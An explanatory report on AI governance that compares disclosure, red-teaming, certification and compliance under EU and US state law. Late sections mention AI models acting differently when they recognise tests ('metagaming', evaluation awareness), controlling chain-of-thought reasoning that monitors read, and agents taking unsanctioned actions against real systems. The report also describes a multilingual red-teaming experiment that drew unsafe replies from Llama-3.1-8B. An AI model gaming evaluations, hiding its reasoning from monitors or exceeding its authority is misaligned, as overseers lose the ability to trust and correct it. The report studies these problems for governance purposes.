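# Trade-offs among disclosure, adversarial testing, certification and compliance in AI governance

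## What do disclosure, adversarial testing, certification and compliance each do?

AI governance covers the laws, standards and practices that societies use to keep AI safe and hold its makers accountable. Much of it deals with the fact that companies know more about the AI systems they build than the people who buy them, regulate them or live with their effects. These companies also profit when people believe their systems are safe.

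Disclosure means telling the public, customers, a regulator or an auditor how a developer tested a system, what the tests found and what they did not cover. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully in order to find its faults. Certification is a written statement by a body other than the developer that a product, process or organisation meets stated criteria. Compliance means meeting legal duties and being able to prove it.

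The tools support one another. Developers include red-team findings in the reports they publish, certifiers read those findings, and a law can require any of this. The tools can also undermine one another, because a developer who must publish every fault has a reason to look for fewer.

### What each tool produces

Disclosure produces a report. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, this is usually a system card, a document in which the developer describes a new model's tests and known risks. Customers, researchers, insurers and officials rely on it, mostly without being able to check it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and rarely lets a reader judge whether the result holds elsewhere or whether the developer softened bad findings. Some omissions have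 a good reason. Developers already withhold details of how a model could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, since a malicious reader could use them. Even a candid report can only describe the evaluation gap, the difference between what a test measured and what people need to know about the system in use, and more testing is needed to close it.

The documentation can also vary while the model stays the same. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports the argument that a provider can give European customers full documentation and customers elsewhere only the minimum, because a second set of documents costs little compared with the model itself.

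Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, produces a list of faults, ideally with the steps that reproduce each one. The developer's staff, hired outsiders or automated programs attack the system, and the engineers who must fix it are the first to rely on the results. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats that wording.

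Adversarial testing can prove that a system has particular faults, but not that it has no others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean result from a test of modest size can give real evidence about common harms but not about very rare ones. A list of faults also doesn't show how much each one matters. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and red-team reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do using an ordinary web search. Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teams attack the model and neglect the product, the users and the organisation around it, and that the exercise is only for show unless somebody tracks and repairs the faults.

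In certification, an outside body compares something with stated criteria and then issues a certificate, often with a mark or label for the product. Buyers, insurers and regulators rely on the certificate because they lack the time or access to make the comparison themselves. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, reserves the word "certification" for third parties. When a company vouches for its own product, even through a consultant it controls, the proper term is "declaration". The vocabulary also states that a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

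A certificate cannot show that its criteria were the right ones. It also applies only to what the certifier examined, as it was at the time, and AI products keep changing. Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Certifiers can repeat the checks (surveillance) and suspend or withdraw a certificate, but certification developed around manufactured goods that mostly stay the same between checks.

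Compliance produces a legal file of risk assessments, test records, technical descriptions and incident reports. The developer's lawyers and engineers assemble it, and regulators and courts rely on it. Part of the file may come from conformity assessment, which in product law is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale, carried out by the manufacturer or an outside body. ISO/IEC uses the term more broadly, for demonstrating that anything meets any stated requirement, and does not include the concept of compliance in its vocabulary. The distinction matters in AI because many requirements are not law. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. A developer can therefore conform to much guidance that no court would enforce.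 Even a complete legal file cannot show that a product is safe in respects the legislators did not consider.

### Testing, evaluation, audit and certification

Engineers, auditors and standards bodies often use different terms for the work behind these documents, or use the same term to mean different things. For ISO/IEC, testing means determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure. Software engineers often use the word more narrowly. *AI Assurance* (2026) uses "test" for a pass-or-fail check on a single case, such as whether a model's output arrives in the right format. It uses "evaluation" for a score across many cases, where a person or a second model has to judge the answers. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it. They use "verification" for confirming one particular claim,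 such as how much computing power a developer used in training.

An auditor gathers evidence to determine how far a product or organisation meets a set of requirements. A certifier may then issue a certificate, which is a formal statement of the conclusion. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, asking it for the maximum dose of one painkiller and checking the reply is a test, and scoring it on a large set of such questions is an evaluation. An auditor would check whether that evaluation met the relevant standard, who ran it and whether the records support the reported score, and a certifier would formally confirm the conclusion. Errors at one stage carry over to the next, so a certificate can be worthless despite an impeccable audit if the evaluation was badly chosen.

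The term "audit" still has no settled meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it only for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" when the developer's processes are also examined, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after something has gone wrong.

Red-teaming doesn't fit neatly into the sequence. A human red-teamer can choose each attack based on the last reply, whereas a benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks fixed in advance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated attack tools have blurred this distinction, and cites Anthropic's view that red-teaming is a qualitative approach that can precede quantitative evaluation.

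*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), sorts assurance by purpose, separating checks against an existing standard, such as certification, from open-ended searches for risk, such as red-teaming. Checks against a standard need an independent party and give consistent results. Open-ended searches need judgement and knowledge of the setting, and insiders can do them. CDEI saw people confuse the two. Some used impact assessments to try to prove conformity with a standard, which made the work complex and burdensome, while others expected audits to answer questions too broad for a fixed standard. CDEI prefers that the developer search for faults internally and an outside body then test the results.

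### What a certificate can cover

A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs itself, including who approves a release, how staff record risks and how the organisation handles complaints. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, as one of the two best-known examples. ISO/IEC 42001 is the counterpart for AI. A product certificate covers a particular system, while a personal certificate covers someone's training and skill, as in medicine.

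Buyers often mistake certification of an organisation's management system for certification of its product, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), which records the conclusions of an international group of experts. Certifiers follow different rules for each (ISO/IEC 17021 for management systems, 17065 for products), and some laws may require certification of the specific system when its use is high-risk. The group also found that early AI management standards set out how an organisation should make decisions but not whether those decisions should aim at safety, efficiency or profit. It recommended joint certificates covering both the organisation and the product.

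Accreditation adds a check on the certifiers. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Under such a scheme, UKAS vouches for the certifier's competence and the certifier vouches for the developer's management system, but neither vouches for the developer's products.

Certification for the people who check AI is at an earlier stage. For its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) chose among certifying individuals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the department put individuals first. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association techUK, describes a new consortium that will spend its first year on a code of ethics, a skills framework and a map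 of the information that auditors need from clients. This slow pace is normal, according to CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), which drew on interviews in fields from aerospace to bioethics. It found that certification is consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, because it depends on settled standards and methods of checking.

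### How the tools affect one another

Four tools make six pairs, and each pair can work for or against accountability.

| Pair | One way it helps | One way it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and adversarial testing | Published findings show other testers where to look | Published attack details help people misuse the system |
| Disclosure and certification | A published scope and date let buyers see what the certificate covers | Buyers accept the certificate in place of test results, so the developer publishes less |
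| Disclosure and compliance | A legal duty brings out bad news that a developer would rather keep quiet | Lawyers cut reports to the legal minimum, since opponents can use them in court |
| Adversarial testing and certification | Red-teamers find faults that the certifier's criteria miss | Repairing a fault changes the product, and the certificate then describes an older version |
| Adversarial testing and compliance | A legal duty secures time and money for testing | A recorded fault can create liability, so the developer has a reason not to look |
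| Certification and compliance | A certificate gives a regulator ready-made evidence | A developer treats the certificate as the whole of its legal duty |

Several of the entries on the right arise because knowing about a fault helps a company's engineers but creates difficulties for its lawyers. As an example of the benefit, Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed. That depended on the developers' willingness to act. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its own findings, so such a body can only report the problems and hope the developer fixes them.

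### Text-based and embodied systems

Much of current AI red-teaming practice developed around chatbots. The balance among the four tools changes with embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle. For example, an invented company called Tarnwick sells one AI model in two forms. The first is a chat assistant for phones and laptops. The second is a home robot that fetches things, tidies and loads the dishwasher, using the model to interpret its owner's requests and choose its movements.

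Suppose the model confuses two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed. If the chat assistant recommends the mixture, a user may doubt the advice or see a correction in time, but once the robot has poured it, nobody can undo that. Harm from the robot is therefore harder to reverse, though the difference is one of degree. Text can also do permanent damage, for instance by giving away a secret, and text-based models now often work as agents that take actions on computers. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Their survey also found that incident-reporting rules lacked a way to escalate a case on the ground that the harm would be irreversible.

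Tarnwick can also change the chat assistant faster than the robot after release, because replacing the model on its own servers gives every user the new version at once. A robot may be switched off or unreachable when an update goes out. If the fault is in a gripper or camera, a software update may not fix it, and someone has to repair or recall the machine. Fast repair suits red-teaming better than certification, because every change makes the certificate out of date.

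The robot also takes more resources to test than the chat assistant. An attack on the chat assistant is a piece of text, which a program can vary and repeat easily. A trial with the robot needs a machine, a room and a person to reset everything afterwards, and it may break the machine. Tarnwick can run simulated trials instead, but these widen the evaluation gap because a simulated kitchen leaves out some features of a real one.

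The chat assistant and the robot also differ in who can observe a failure. Tarnwick's servers can record what the chat assistant wrote, and an outside researcher can often enter the same request to see whether the fault recurs, but usually neither can see what the user did with the advice. When the robot spills something, the family sees it, but Tarnwick may never find out unless they complain or have agreed to share recordings from inside their home. A researcher without a robot cannot reproduce the spill.

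Tarnwick has a red team, publishes a system card, holds a management-system certificate and keeps a legal file for each product. The red team mostly tests the chat assistant, where attacks take little effort. Tarnwick puts each improved version of the model into both the assistant and the robot. A shopper who sees the certificate in the robot's brochure could easily think someone independent has checked the robot.

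## What do current laws and agreements require, and in what order?

Tarnwick's management-system certificate is voluntary. Its legal duties depend on where it sells and what its products are for. The European Union regulates AI mostly by use, with extra rules for the most capable models. Several American states regulate the companies that build those models. The order of steps also differs. The EU set the legal duties first and is still waiting for most of the technical standards that would explain how to meet them. California began with disclosure and is now working out who may audit AI, whereas Illinois has already ordered annual audits.

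| Instrument | What it demands | From when | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Testing, a legal file and a conformity assessment, which the provider often carries out itself | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Regulators, and a notified body if the provider uses one; the public sees a register entry |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, risk reduction and incident reports | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office |
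| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Open-ended testing, outside evaluation with two exceptions, and a report before release | July 2025 | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, published model reports and incident reports | 1 January 2026 | The public; incident reports go to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | A published safety plan and incident reports | 1 January 2027 | The public; incident reports go to the state |
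| Illinois SB 315 | A published framework, published model reports and a yearly outside audit | Enacted 2026 | The public, as far as the publication rules reach |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for auditors and a state register of them | Enacted 2026 | No test results; the rules concern auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors | Enacted 2026 | State legislators |

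### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses outright. The European Commission's online guide, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring and, since December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The law imposes heavier duties on uses it classes as high-risk. It lists some of these, such as ranking job applicants, scoring exams, deciding on loans and identifying people at a distance by their faces. AI also counts as high-risk when it performs a safety function in certain products the EU already regulates, for example in robot-assisted surgery.

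The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must assess and reduce the system's risks, test it, keep technical records and run a quality management system. The system must also withstand attacks, including inputs designed to make it fail. A provider would struggle to show this without some adversarial testing, but the high-risk rules do not explicitly require a red team.

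Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. For most uses on the list, the provider does this alone and signs a declaration, so the law requires no certification. For biometric systems, a provider that has fully followed harmonised standards may either assess itself or hire a notified body, but if the standards do not exist, it must hire a notified body. Finishing the standards will therefore reduce compulsory outside checking of biometric systems. AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment that the product's safety law prescribes, which does not always involve a notified body.

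Most of what the provider learns stays in its legal file. Regulators can request the file, and national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through them. The public sees only an entry in an EU database. In 2026 the EU reduced what that entry must contain for companies that decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk. They must still register the system and state which exemption they claim, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons. They keep the full reasoning on file, and authorities can request it.

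That change came in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly postponed the high-risk duties. The start date for listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette and the authority on such dates, records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, instead gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date. Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), gives the result as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The regulation took effect on 27 July.

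A high-risk system already on the market when the new dates arrive is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. The European Union goes by the date the first unit of that type and model went on sale. Suppose that in November 2027 Tarnwick launches a program that ranks job applicants. It can still sell the same version in 2030 without a conformity assessment. But if its red team finds that the program marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, and fixing this requires a significant design change, Tarnwick must bring the whole product up to the legal standard. A company in that position has a reason to prefer small repairs, or to describe large ones as small. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

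### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, which have many uses, separately from high-risk systems. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

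Since August 2025, the developers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act expressly requires developers to conduct and document adversarial testing. No other instrument in the table requires red-teaming as clearly. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, has been able to fine them since August 2026.

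The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code. The code's safety chapter for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out what a signatory does from early testing to release. The company first decides how much risk it would accept, normally by defining tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. It adds a safety margin in case its tests missed some of what the model can do. It then runs state-of-the-art evaluations. These must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and the code lists red-teaming as one of several suitable methods. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add protections and assess it again.

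The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, summarises the rule on external testing before release. Qualified independent evaluators must assess the model unless the developer has shown that it is about as safe as an existing one, or has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and found none suitable. The second exception makes the duty depend on the supply of evaluators. As long as few firms can do this work to the required standard of security, a developer can honestly report that it searched and found none.

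After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety protections. With the less protected version, testers can distinguish the model's capabilities from the effects of its filters. The signatory may not train its models on these tests without the evaluators' permission, because a model could learn the answers. It also promises not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as they do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or use the findings as a threat. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

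The most detailed disclosure in the EU system is the Model Report, which the signatory gives to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The signatory has to justify accepting the remaining risk and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also supplies the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five randomly chosen examples of test inputs and the model's outputs, and officials may ask for more. The examples are useful because officials cannot tell from a score alone whether the questions were easy or the marking generous. The signatory also describes the access and resources that its internal and outside evaluators had.

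Ordinary readers get much less, because signatories publish a summary of the report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. A hospital choosing between two models will therefore rarely see a developer's explanation of when its safety case would fail. The AI Office also hears about accidents first. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

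Signing the code remains optional, and Meta declined when it came out in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and find their own way to show that they do. Signatories get a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but they are not presumed to comply. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union noted that such codes "have limited legal effect" and gave this as a reason for removing the Commission's power to approve them by formal legal act.

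### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. Tarnwick, preparing its program for ranking job applicants, would have to choose a measure of accuracy and a passing score, and be ready to defend both. A harmonised standard would specify how to measure and record accuracy. If Tarnwick followed it and a regulator still thought the program unlawful, the regulator would have to explain why following the standard was not enough.

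A standard goes through several stages before it creates a presumption of conformity with the law. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their committees draft the text, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An annex matches the clauses to articles of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. National standards bodies then comment and vote. Finally, the Commission reviews the result and cites it in the Official Journal. From then on, according to the European Ombudsman, manufacturers who rely on the standard are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding legislation. A company that follows a finished standard before it is cited may build a better product, but it gains no such presumption.

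This process has run far behind schedule for the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, which they also missed. By October 2026 one harmonised standard was in place and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

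The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. Reports give different dates for it because they describe different stages. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July. They had published it by the end of that month. The presumption of conformity began on 14 October, after the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal.

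EN 18286 supports a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which concerns how a provider organises its work. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are to follow. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the notice that announced the standard, says "This standard changes everything", which is an exaggeration for now. Tarnwick could follow EN 18286 perfectly and gain no presumption that its program ranks applicants accurately. The EU has begun with the kind of requirement that buyers most easily mistake for approval of the product.

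### Three responses to late standards

When standards are late, legislators can postpone the duty, apply it without the standards, or temporarily let companies assess themselves. The EU postponed the duty because, according to the amendment, standards and official guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, and the added costs of keeping the original date would outweigh the benefits.

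The strongest practical argument for waiting for common standards is that companies may otherwise have to do the work twice. A small company that spends 2026 building records around its own interpretation of "appropriate accuracy" may find in 2028 that the standard requires a different measure. Large companies can absorb the cost of redoing the work, and can pay lawyers to argue that their interpretation was right. Without common standards, the 27 EU countries may also interpret the same article differently, so a product could pass in one country and fail in another. Notified bodies need agreed criteria too, because without them a certificate mostly reflects the opinion of the body that issued it.

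Critics respond that a new deadline does not produce standards. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's defects lie in its design. Standards meant to cover healthcare, policing and education may suit one field and mean little in another. Products that fall under several laws need notified bodies competent in all of them, and few such bodies exist. On this view, the delay prolongs companies' uncertainty. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, also says that "a delay is not a solution". However, Raposo also criticises the EU for demanding too much of high-risk systems, and calls for substantive changes rather than earlier application of the Act.

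The shortage of notified bodies may outlast the shortage of standards. The amendment lets bodies that already certify products under other EU laws assess high-risk AI for eighteen months from 27 July 2026, on certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, so these bodies will need designation under the AI Act by then. The EU has tried to make designation easier with a single application and a combined assessment.

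The delay also has a drawback that the EU's stated reasons leave out. Each month, more systems can reach the market before the duties begin and then remain exempt as long as they are unchanged. For listed uses, the postponement added sixteen months of launches, and companies that know the date in advance can launch earlier to avoid the duties. People whom such a system rejects for a job or a loan in 2029 may have none of the protection that the high-risk rules would have given them.

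The Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, would have linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards and guidance, with the present dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This makes planning easier, but the duties will now begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. Other standards that move at the same speed would have to be ready by early September 2027, and companies would then have only weeks to apply them.

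That second option is lawful because, as Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, standards are voluntary and a provider can demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Act does legally need national authorities to enforce it, and Caroli regards the member states' delays in creating them as the more substantial cause of the postponement. This weakens the usual explanation for the postponement, but the lack of authorities provides another, since a duty that nobody can enforce does little for the public and may disadvantage the companies that obey it.

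For general-purpose models, the EU started legal duties before standards were ready. Developers have had these duties since August 2025, although no harmonised standard exists or has been requested, and the Code of Practice fills part of the gap. High-risk systems are harder to handle this way because they come from thousands of firms, many of them small, under dozens of national authorities. Only a few wealthy companies train general-purpose models above the threshold, and they can negotiate with a single office in Brussels. Still, the example makes it hard to argue that duties cannot start before standards do. A code for one or two listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, might have allowed duties to start earlier for those uses.

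Under interim self-assessment, the provider would test its product against the text of the law, record how it did so and sign a temporary declaration, which it would replace once the standard was available. Regulators would get records early and could see where companies interpreted the law differently, which might help the people drafting the standards. But each company would set its own pass mark, so customers could not compare the growing number of declarations. A company that had declared its product satisfactory would also have little incentive to look for problems.

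For most listed uses, this option would also be closer to the EU's permanent system than its name suggests, because providers will assess their own systems even after the standards arrive. It would matter most for biometric systems, which a notified body must assess while there are no standards. For those systems, the option would remove an outside check when the criteria are least settled.

The case for delay is therefore stronger for AI that needs a notified body than for AI that companies assess themselves. An outside assessor can do little without criteria or legal authority, while a company that assesses its own AI could already keep test records, tell customers about known limits and correct them when the standard arrives. Yet the EU postponed the rules by sixteen months for self-assessed AI and by twelve for AI that needs a notified body, although the rules for products still start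 later.

### State laws in the United States

American legislators have begun with disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

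Some of the information goes only to the state. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also sends the office summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which includes a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. Companies are therefore legally held to commitments they wrote themselves, and vague commitments are easier to meet.

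*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains the reason for this order. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may lock in the wrong practices, but waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, which can inform later laws, while government bodies check the companies' claims. How well this works depends on choices California still faces, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. Singer and colleagues also conclude that the state needs to become better able to evaluate AI. Otherwise, California would collect many company statements but verify few of them.

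New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than SB 53's ordinary one. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires independent audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigned for such laws, describes the audit requirement as the bill's foundation. Frontier developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, update it every year, and issue a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. An independent auditor must then examine the developers annually, under rules on the auditor's access, record-keeping and the publication of results.

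Audits happen once a year, and a developer may release several models between them, so the auditor will often be judging the company's practices on systems the company has already replaced. The developer also reports on each model before deploying it, but that report gives only the developer's own account.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts agree little about the key risks. In Illinois, an auditor can at least compare a developer's conduct with its published framework. That would expose a developer that promised a test and skipped it, but it would not show whether the test was any good, so a developer that promised little could still pass.

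California is developing audit criteria and a register of auditors before it makes audits compulsory. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check AI developers against set criteria. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license independent verification organisations, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

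Both orders carry a risk. Illinois may get several years of audits that cannot be compared with one another, although the auditors will gain experience that a working group could use. California may end up with careful standards but no law requiring frontier developers to be audited against them. If registration under AB 1405 is slow, the bill could also reduce the supply of auditors just as developers start looking for them to comply with Illinois law. The states have a common starting point in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the federal standards agency NIST published in 2023 and is now updating. The Transparency Coalition reports that state legislators are using it as a baseline.

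The federal government could still disrupt these arrangements. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute. In November 2026 Singer and colleagues were still advising California on how to carry out SB 53, and they described the federal government as struggling with similar questions. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking it does not in itself violate any state law. If Congress overrode the state laws, developers who signed the EU code would still have to send the AI Office a report before selling a new model in Europe.

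## How much can a developer reveal about the gaps in its tests?

SB 53, the EU code and similar rules require developers to report on their tests. A developer can comply by publishing an accurate score and still mislead readers about the product, because the test covers less than they assume. To judge the score, readers need to know about the gaps in the test. How much a developer can safely reveal depends largely on the kind of gap.

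### Kinds of evaluation gap

Some risks go untested because nobody has built a test for them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This matters because developers read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Nobody knew about the skill when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. At the time, Google could have disclosed at most a list of the risks it had looked for.

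Other tests cover the right risk but leave out some of the users. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares such tests to the calibration of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated the devices mostly on light-skinned people. Decades later, researchers found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

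Testers may also do too little to draw out what a model can do, which is called under-elicitation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the official version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, because the test software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI then ran the test with software that kept the reasoning and reported that its model beat Opus 5, a leading rival. Under-elicitation is more serious in tests of dangerous skills, where it makes a model look safer than it is, than in tests of useful ones, where it only embarrasses the company.

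A test can also measure the wrong thing. Gaikwad tried copyright requests in several languages and found that a model would reproduce English song lyrics but not Yoruba ones. The model couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics, which made it look better behaved in Yoruba than in English. Gaikwad left those results out.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. This ability, called evaluation awareness, makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. The test method itself can reveal the test. Many safety tests insert invented text into the model's side of a conversation and record how the model continues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether models notice this tampering, since a model that notices it may be reacting to the tampering instead of to the situation. OpenAI describes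 a broader category, "metagaming", which includes following instructions because a monitor might catch a violation. A model can reason this way without believing that it is in a test, so a developer who counts only remarks such as "this looks like a test" will miss some cases.

### Harms outside the threat model

In a September 2026 paper, Gaikwad argues that companies still need human testers, while accepting studies in which automated red-teaming found more faults than human red-teaming, at lower cost. Every benchmark has a threat model, meaning the harms, types of attack and settings that it covers. A program can search that list more thoroughly than a person can, but it cannot identify what is missing from it. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a threat model was written for and the people who use the system.

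Cryptography had a similar problem. For about two decades, academics judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and traced almost all of it to errors in implementation, deployment and human procedures. Researchers from outside the original field later widened the threat model further, for instance by recovering a secret key from the time a computer took to use it. Gaikwad thinks AI testing needs outsiders for the same reason.

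To see whether the gap persists, Gaikwad put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, to the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model received each request in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a second model judged the replies. Gaikwad excluded the copyright requests, which left 75 in each language, and counted no unsafe replies in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3 percent) in the other languages. Of the 35 unsafe replies, 24 came from the one-third of requests that supplied background material.

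The experiment is small, and no native speakers checked the judge's labels. The 375 requests are the same 75 in five languages, so they are not independent, and the reported p-value of 0.0013 overstates the strength of the evidence. Zero out of 75 in English is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent. However, other work has reached a similar conclusion. Gaikwad cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark based on queries from 155 African experts, which found that English-centred tests overstate safety in other languages.

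More importantly, the experiment supports only part of the argument. HarmBench already listed every harm the experiment covered, and programs did both the translating and the judging. Automated testing exposed the gap once a person had chosen the languages. The experiment therefore does not test whether people from other settings discover new kinds of harm that programs would miss.

Gaikwad accepts that it helps when developers learn about such harms after release and fix them: in late 2023, researchers reported a 79 percent success rate for attacks on GPT-4, far above the rate in the new experiment, although the model and method were different. But fixes depend on reports, and incident databases draw mostly on news in English, so a harm that nobody reports in English may stay off the list however fast the developer makes repairs.

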